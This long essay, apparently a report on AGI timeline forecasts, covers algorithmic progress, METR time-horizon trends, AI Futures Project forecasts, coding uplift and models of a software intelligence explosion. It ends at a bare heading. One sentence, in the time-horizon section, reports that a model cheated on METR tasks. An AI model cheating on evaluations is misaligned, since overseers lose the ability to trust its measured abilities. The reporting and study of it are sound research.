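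Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. However, the compute savings from the two kinds don't multiply. The separate savings of 12.0× and 3.7× have a product of 44×, but upgrading both together saved only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The product is nearly three times the actual saving, a gap similar to the one between 21.7× and 7.9×.

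Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn even from mediocre text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs but harmed sufficiently large ones. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports Nvidia tests on models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Changing only the dataset raised the average score from 53.2 to 60.1, a larger gain than the paper's new network component produced. Those runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as Patel and Han's largest, so the effect of data quality does not vanish at that scale.

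Gundlach is only partly persuaded that better data explains the gains. He thinks OpenAI trained GPT-2 inefficiently, repeating the same text many times, and that much of the apparent gain from better data came from learning how much text to use. He estimates that better data quality alone gave a 2× to 4× gain over the period, but he finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

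The answer matters for the date of AGI because the two sources of progress have different limits. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed archive only so much by filtering it. They can also pay experts to write new material, but Millidge expects AGI slightly later because they need to do this. He thinks an AGI must have a general ability to learn, which a company's models still lack if it has to make special examples for each skill. Like LeCun's point about learning to drive, this matters less if AGI only has to do existing jobs.

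### Reasoning models

The largest recent advance came after the period that Gundlach's team studied. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this change in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They plotted the scores of earlier GPT models against training compute to estimate how much an ordinary model would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science, it would have needed about nine times the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

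Across several models and tests, estimates of the gain ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. For Anthropic's models, roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer. The extra training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute used, but longer thinking made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, and the early version of o1 was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing.

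Reasoning training is the best recent evidence for the importance of algorithms, since abilities jumped without a much larger training run. But it depended on earlier scaling. The method rewards a model for correct answers, so the model must sometimes answer correctly before it can learn. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Somebody could have had the idea in 2019, but it would probably have seemed not to work.

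### Did algorithms matter more than hardware?

The experiments don't support the claim that algorithms mattered more than compute in the years up to 2023. Gundlach's team estimated that compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year, compared with 2.1× for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 66 percent of the progress and algorithms for 34 percent.

Even this division credits algorithms with some gains that could be credited to hardware. The Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute scale of 2017, and about 1,300 times as efficient at the scale of 2023 with the Chinchilla correction. The extra factor of 17 required both better methods and larger computers, so any rule for dividing it between them is arbitrary.

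We can avoid dividing the credit by asking how long hardware growth would have taken to make up for not having the Transformer. At 4.1× a year, compute takes about three years to grow 77-fold and five years to grow 1,300-fold. With only LSTMs, the field would have matched the Transformers of 2017 in about 2020 and those of 2023 in about 2028. It might have taken longer, because an LSTM has to read text in order and can't make full use of thousands of chips at once. Patel and Han make a similar point about many improvements in model design, whose main value was to make larger training runs possible.

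On these figures, the Transformer, one of the most important inventions in modern AI, brought progress forward by three to five years, as long as compute kept growing. Without that growth, the LSTM would never have caught up, but the Transformer would also not have improved on its 2017 performance.

The same dependence changes forecasts that assume companies stop expanding their compute. The earlier example had a millionfold gap in effective compute. If algorithms improve by the 1.6× a year that Gundlach measured with model size and data held fixed, rather than the usual 3×, the wait to close that gap rises from 13 years to 29 with compute frozen, but only from six to eight with compute growing 3.6× a year. The lower rate leaves out better data and reasoning, so 29 years is probably too long, but a freeze on compute would still delay AGI by more than the usual rate suggests. A freeze would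 also make it harder for AI to speed up its own development through better methods alone.

Forethought argues that scale dependence makes future progress harder to predict in both directions. Progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect AGI later if compute stops growing. But each increase in scale may make new methods worthwhile, and past experiments can't show how good those methods will be.

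### Steady steps or rare jumps

Most records in the speed competition improved modestly on the previous one, which looks like steady progress. Gundlach's team found much more uneven progress over the longer period, with the Transformer alone responsible for 72 percent of the gain. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei describing a mix of the two patterns, in which companies find many savings of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and an occasional one of about 10×.

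A smooth trend in measured efficiency can't show whether progress comes from many small steps or a few jumps. After 2017, measured efficiency could have kept rising every year without any further discoveries, because the Transformer's benefits grew with larger training runs. A forecaster who saw only the trend would have inferred a steady supply of new ideas. Extending the trend is reasonable if progress comes in many small steps, but if it comes from a few jumps whose value grows with compute, the trend will slow when spending does, regardless of research effort.

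Jumps also make the date of AGI less certain. The Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning models make three large advances in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026. If such advances keep arriving at random at that average rate, there is a 34 percent chance of none in the next five years and a 9 percent chance of three or more. When compute grows 3.6× a year, an advance equivalent to 10 times the compute saves 1.8 years, so three of them would bring the date forward by a little over five years.

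Three examples chosen with hindsight are a weak basis for estimating a rate, and AI that helps with research could raise that rate. The calculation also treats every jump as a reduction in the compute needed, so it can't include the kind of discovery McCarthy thought was missing.

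## Forecasts that extend trends in what AI can do

Nobody can measure in advance how much effective compute AGI will take. Some forecasters avoid the problem by extending the trend in what AI systems can do until it reaches the ability they care about. Better algorithms and bigger training runs both contribute to this trend, so the forecaster does not have to separate their effects.

The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, which appeared earlier as a way to measure algorithmic progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the measure of difficulty. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of completing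 it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here H is the 50 percent time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The odds of success are about even across two-hour tasks as a group, but they vary widely from task to task. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

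The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fifth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
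| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too uncertain to give |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR gets a doubling time of 131 days using only models since 2023, and 89 days using only models since 2024.

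The measured speed depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the measured horizon of the same GPT-5 model rose by 55 percent. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least reliable, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

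On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She did not treat the 12 hours as exact, because the uncertainty interval extended to 66 hours.

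By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

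### How long a task must AI complete?

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings still needed:

time to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

By May 2026, the best horizon at 80 percent success was 3.1 hours. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so the horizon would need to double 9.3 times to reach it. The table starts from May 2026 and applies METR's three doubling times. METR fitted these to 50 percent horizons, but it finds very similar trends at 80 percent.

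| Required 80 percent horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 5.7 | October 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| One year of work | 9.3 | August 2028 | September 2029 | May 2031 |
| Three years of work | 10.9 | January 2029 | April 2030 | March 2032 |

The dates are close together, but the data don't show that any of these horizons amounts to AGI. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or a freelancer could do, since the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some essential kind of work is a thousand times shorter than the software horizon but grows equally fast, it will reach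 any given length ten doublings later, or 3.6 years at 131 days each.

Horizons vary widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times as long on tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's collection, and a third to a half as long on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. The horizon on the easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times as long as on the randomly picked ones, which equals about two years of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

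A longer horizon may not help much with some kinds of work. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't check either kind of work the way it can check code or a mathematical proof.

### Will the doublings keep the same pace?

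METR chose an exponential curve because it fit the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR did not use a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because the data showed no slowdown. Without a slowdown to fit, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but a ceiling could still exist.

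Some also argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 131 days, a one-year horizon would arrive in August 2028 instead of September 2029, and the horizon would become infinite in December 2029. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but a change in the trend too small to detect in today's data can determine whether the calculation ever reaches human ability.

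In contrast, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth has been fast recently because companies moved compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. Even so, the post says the current rate suggests a median of three years to AGI.

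### AI 2027 and its later dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relied mainly on METR's trend until August 2026. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April. That November, they added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

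The group's main milestone since then has been the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. An Automated Coder need not be AGI, since it might only be able to write software. The group uses "AGI" to mean "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

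| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's new tasks showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Over ten doublings, Kokotajlo's cut alone brings the date forward by 15 months.

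Only part of Kokotajlo's revision came from a measurement. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential, that saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

### A forecast with three inputs

By August the group had found a method it preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. They turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1× means that AI makes no difference, so they track the uplift minus one and assume that this excess grows exponentially:

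months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× now, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20×. The excess over 1× must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Months to wait | Automated Coder arrives |
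|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.04× | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now | 1.2× | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4× | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Uplift needed | 10× | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed | 32× | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift needed | 100× | 33 | May 2029 |

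The required uplift affects the forecast date least, so people can disagree about it without changing the date much. This is an advantage over time horizons. The full AI Futures Model gives a required uplift of 32×, and Kokotajlo used a lower figure because AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

Today's uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study from February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×. METR thinks this is too low, because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4× on average. The difference between 1.04× and 4× moves the forecast by 31 months.

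The doubling time comes from the same employees' estimates, which rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The amount above 1× grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the last survey followed an unusually large jump in ability with Mythos Preview. He then lengthened it to 5 months to take account of researchers who thought growth was slower.

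He argues that employees may exaggerate, but that this affects the trend only if they exaggerate more than they used to. His own figures suggest that they might, since he put uplift at 2× in August, half of what employees had reported in April. If their earlier answer of 1.25× was accurate and the true April figure was 2×, the uplift above 1× had doubled only twice in seven months, from 0.25 to 1. The same correction for Mythos Preview would give a doubling time of about six months.

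A November experiment gives some support for rapid growth. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. But this was a pilot with one clearly scored task, the kind AI does best.

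### Why the co-authors' late dates are 40 years apart

The full model adds effects that the simple formula leaves out, including AI's help with AI research, and each author then adjusts the result by judgement. Lifland and colleagues gave these forecasts for an Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
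| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10th percentiles are five months apart and the medians 26 months, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Uncertainty about the three inputs can't account for dates like 2050 and 2070, which would require a break in the trend. Even with the most pessimistic values in the earlier table (an uplift of 1.04× now, a ten-month doubling time and a required uplift of 100×), the Automated Coder arrives in January 2036.

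Lifland allows for unnoticed mistakes in the model, and experience supports doing so. The group's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he moved it to 2030 by instinct and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The current model also assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and he worries that progress could slow where developers can't use AI to generate good practice material.

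Halstead suspects that AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill. Engineers would then still have to check its work, and uplift would grow more slowly. For this and other reasons, he cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90 percent to 80 percent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would make the late dates even later. The slowdown would have little effect if an Automated Coder needs only slightly more effective compute than today's models have, but if it needs much more, growth would slow before that level is reached, and each further doubling would take longer.

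Kokotajlo accepted the model's output almost unchanged. He was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all depend on the same projections of compute and research. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views.

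All these dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or voluntary pause. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect an Automated Coder later than the dates in the table.

### What changed after August

On 5 November, METR published an estimate that changed the forecasts more than any new model had. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, its staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

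The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9×, with an interval of 1.5× to 2.8×, and reports that it falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders also can't check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

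Five days later, in the revision mentioned earlier, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027. Their new milestone was a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. They now also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

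They interpret METR's result as meaning that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7× in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their model had given that less than a 4 percent chance. One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7×, and gives a median of February 2027. That date deserves little weight, because discarding more than 96 percent of a model's runs leaves its most extreme ones, and such an unlikely result may mean that the model is wrong. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on this filtering, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

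In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that forecasters reacted too quickly. He argues that METR's report is about automating AI research, while people who expect AGI much later usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is expert at everything. Even a superhuman researcher could need a long time to collect data about other kinds of work. This is a fair objection to the 35 to 65 percent estimate, but it doesn't affect the forecast for automating AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 percent for 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that many people were correcting for evidence they should have considered months earlier.

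On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Because this wait would recur with every model, Lifland expects it to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, delaying the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed as a rule for the industry, the delays would be about two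 months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. That delay is much shorter than the 26 months between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians.

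## Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own research

An AI that could replace a company's researchers would bring AGI closer mainly by helping to build its own successors. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why the explosion may not follow. Better AI speeds up research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

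If the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no chips or people. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, the boost AI gives to research gradually fades.

### The threshold

Economists describe this balance with one number, the returns to research. This is how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once.

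Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each time its methods become twice as efficient, it does twice as much research per month. But if the returns are r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The time for each doubling, relative to the previous one, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2

This equals 1 when r is 1, about 1.19 when r is 0.8, and about 0.89 when r is 1.2. The table uses six months for the first doubling only as an illustration.

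| | Returns of 0.8 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| 5th doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 10th doubling | 28.5 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| First 3 doublings (8×) | 22 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| First 10 doublings (about 1,000×) | 12 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| First 20 doublings (about 1,000,000×) | 82 years | 10 years | 4 years |

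A forecaster who puts the returns at 0.8 and one who puts them at 1.2 differ by 78 years on how long a millionfold gain will take, but by only six months on an eightfold gain. The returns therefore matter most to people who think AGI will still be far away when AI takes over the research. If AGI is only a few doublings away by then, it arrives soon with either value.

At returns of 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years, which no real process could achieve. Training time would slow progress before then. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists it as one of two main obstacles, since each new generation of AI could take months to train, but concludes that companies might find ways around it.

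### Capability and efficiency

A single measure of research effort treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In this model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both.

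If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that only people can do delay the rest of the research. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, AI takes over more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. He puts efficiency growth at about 2.51× a year and growth in the staff of leading AI companies at about 2.36×:

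log 2.51 / log 2.36 ≈ 1.07

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The loop keeps going only if each doubling makes AI at least twice as efficient.

Whether returns are above the threshold therefore depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. With the same growth in staff, the 1.6× a year that Gundlach measured at a fixed model size would give returns of 0.55, while the usual estimate of 3× would give 1.28. Tadepalli's central estimate would also rise from 1.07 to about 1.26 if his average left out the one source that counts only scale-independent gains.

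Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, then uses METR's task times to estimate how much research work lies in long tasks. His central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. After removing horizon growth due to extra compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

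The evidence on long tasks is thin, since the fit relies on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The 3.45 also comes from his preferred inputs. The median across his simulations is only 2.01, because some of his input ranges extend much further below the preferred values than above them. Still, capability looks less likely than efficiency to be the obstacle.

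Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. The 49 percent depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with only 24 percent for all five other inputs together. Almost none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

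### Whether researchers would run out of experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves out the compute they need for experiments, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A company with a million new AI researchers and no new chips might be unable to test most of their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute got cheaper relative to wages, and used this to estimate an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can replace missing compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually caps the speed of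 research, however many researchers there are.

The estimate is 2.58 if all research compute is treated alike, which would allow an intelligence explosion. It falls to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. In that case, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because each calculation got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that each full-sized experiment got more expensive.

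The 27 observations are too few to decide between these models. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research used a third as much compute as training for every company and year, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

An elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between these results, still makes an explosion less likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. Doubling the number of researchers on fixed chips then multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 percent. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of their previous value, which is below 1.

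Tom Davidson had already answered the general objection about compute in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics often take their elasticities of substitution from the wider economy. One estimate from US manufacturing, 0.7, implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make AI progress only about six times as fast, which he finds implausibly low. He argues that such researchers could design better experiments, end unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips.

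Davidson's best argument concerns full-sized experiments. Over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-full-sized experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which extra staff could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value of, say, 0.7, because the companies were also hiring quickly. Davidson concluded cautiously, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

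### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Experiments are not the only use of compute that could hold AI back. Many past improvements paid off mainly in large training runs, as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers showed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

ability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, ability is 100. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, ability is still 100, because the new algorithms need larger training runs than the company can afford.

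They also give the counter-argument that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept planning larger ones. If compute stopped growing, people or AI would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic researchers with few chips already do to some extent.

The speed competition for training a small GPT-2 is a partial test of this idea. Its rate of improvement, 1.6× a year, is well below the 2.36× at which Tadepalli's efficiency returns reach 1. But far fewer people work on the competition than at the leading companies, so it doesn't show how fast a determined effort could improve efficiency.

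### Dividing the work among many AI researchers

Even with enough compute, a million researchers can't always do a job a million times as fast as one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team today, the factory won't be twice as productive in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. AI research also has steps that must be done in order. Researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to combine their results.

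Standard growth models allow for some duplication, but they assume that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI research, the usual threshold for an explosion still applies. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or research may settle at a higher but steady rate of growth.

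A modest shortfall in useful research could be enough to stop the acceleration. In the earlier table, at returns of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much research as the last. Progress still speeds up, because each doubling lets AI do twice as much research per month. But if coordination problems meant that twice as many AI researchers did only 1.7 times as much useful work, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

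Trammell thinks AI might do better than people here, partly because copies of a model can share code, results and everything they have learned without years of training. This could bring a large one-time gain. Individual AI researchers can also become more intelligent, so progress need not depend only on adding more of them. But for now, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

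Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, but the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and better agents may level off later.

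### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to the threshold. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 has raised this score by roughly 6.5 points. In their rough calibration, the loop sustains itself only if a 6.5-point gain also multiplies research productivity by about 2.7, which means each point must raise productivity by at least 15 percent.

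The productivity gains so far fall short. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI assistance had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity has risen by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 percent. Kokotajlo's preferred estimate of 2× gives about 4 percent. But the gain per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the next one.

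METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This doesn't settle whether research will keep accelerating, because AI can double the speed of research once without increasing it any further.

Data on individual engineers show a similar rise. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each accepted contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, 41 core contributors produced work estimated at 24 hours or more on 2 percent of their working days. A year later, the share was 8 percent. The 2 percent is only two days out of 101, but the share was also about 1 percent in the second half of 2025, when there were many more days to count, so the increase is unlikely to be chance.

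These hours are an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The code is also part of a software product, so it is only indirect evidence about research on new models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. This figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

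### Testing AI's research judgement

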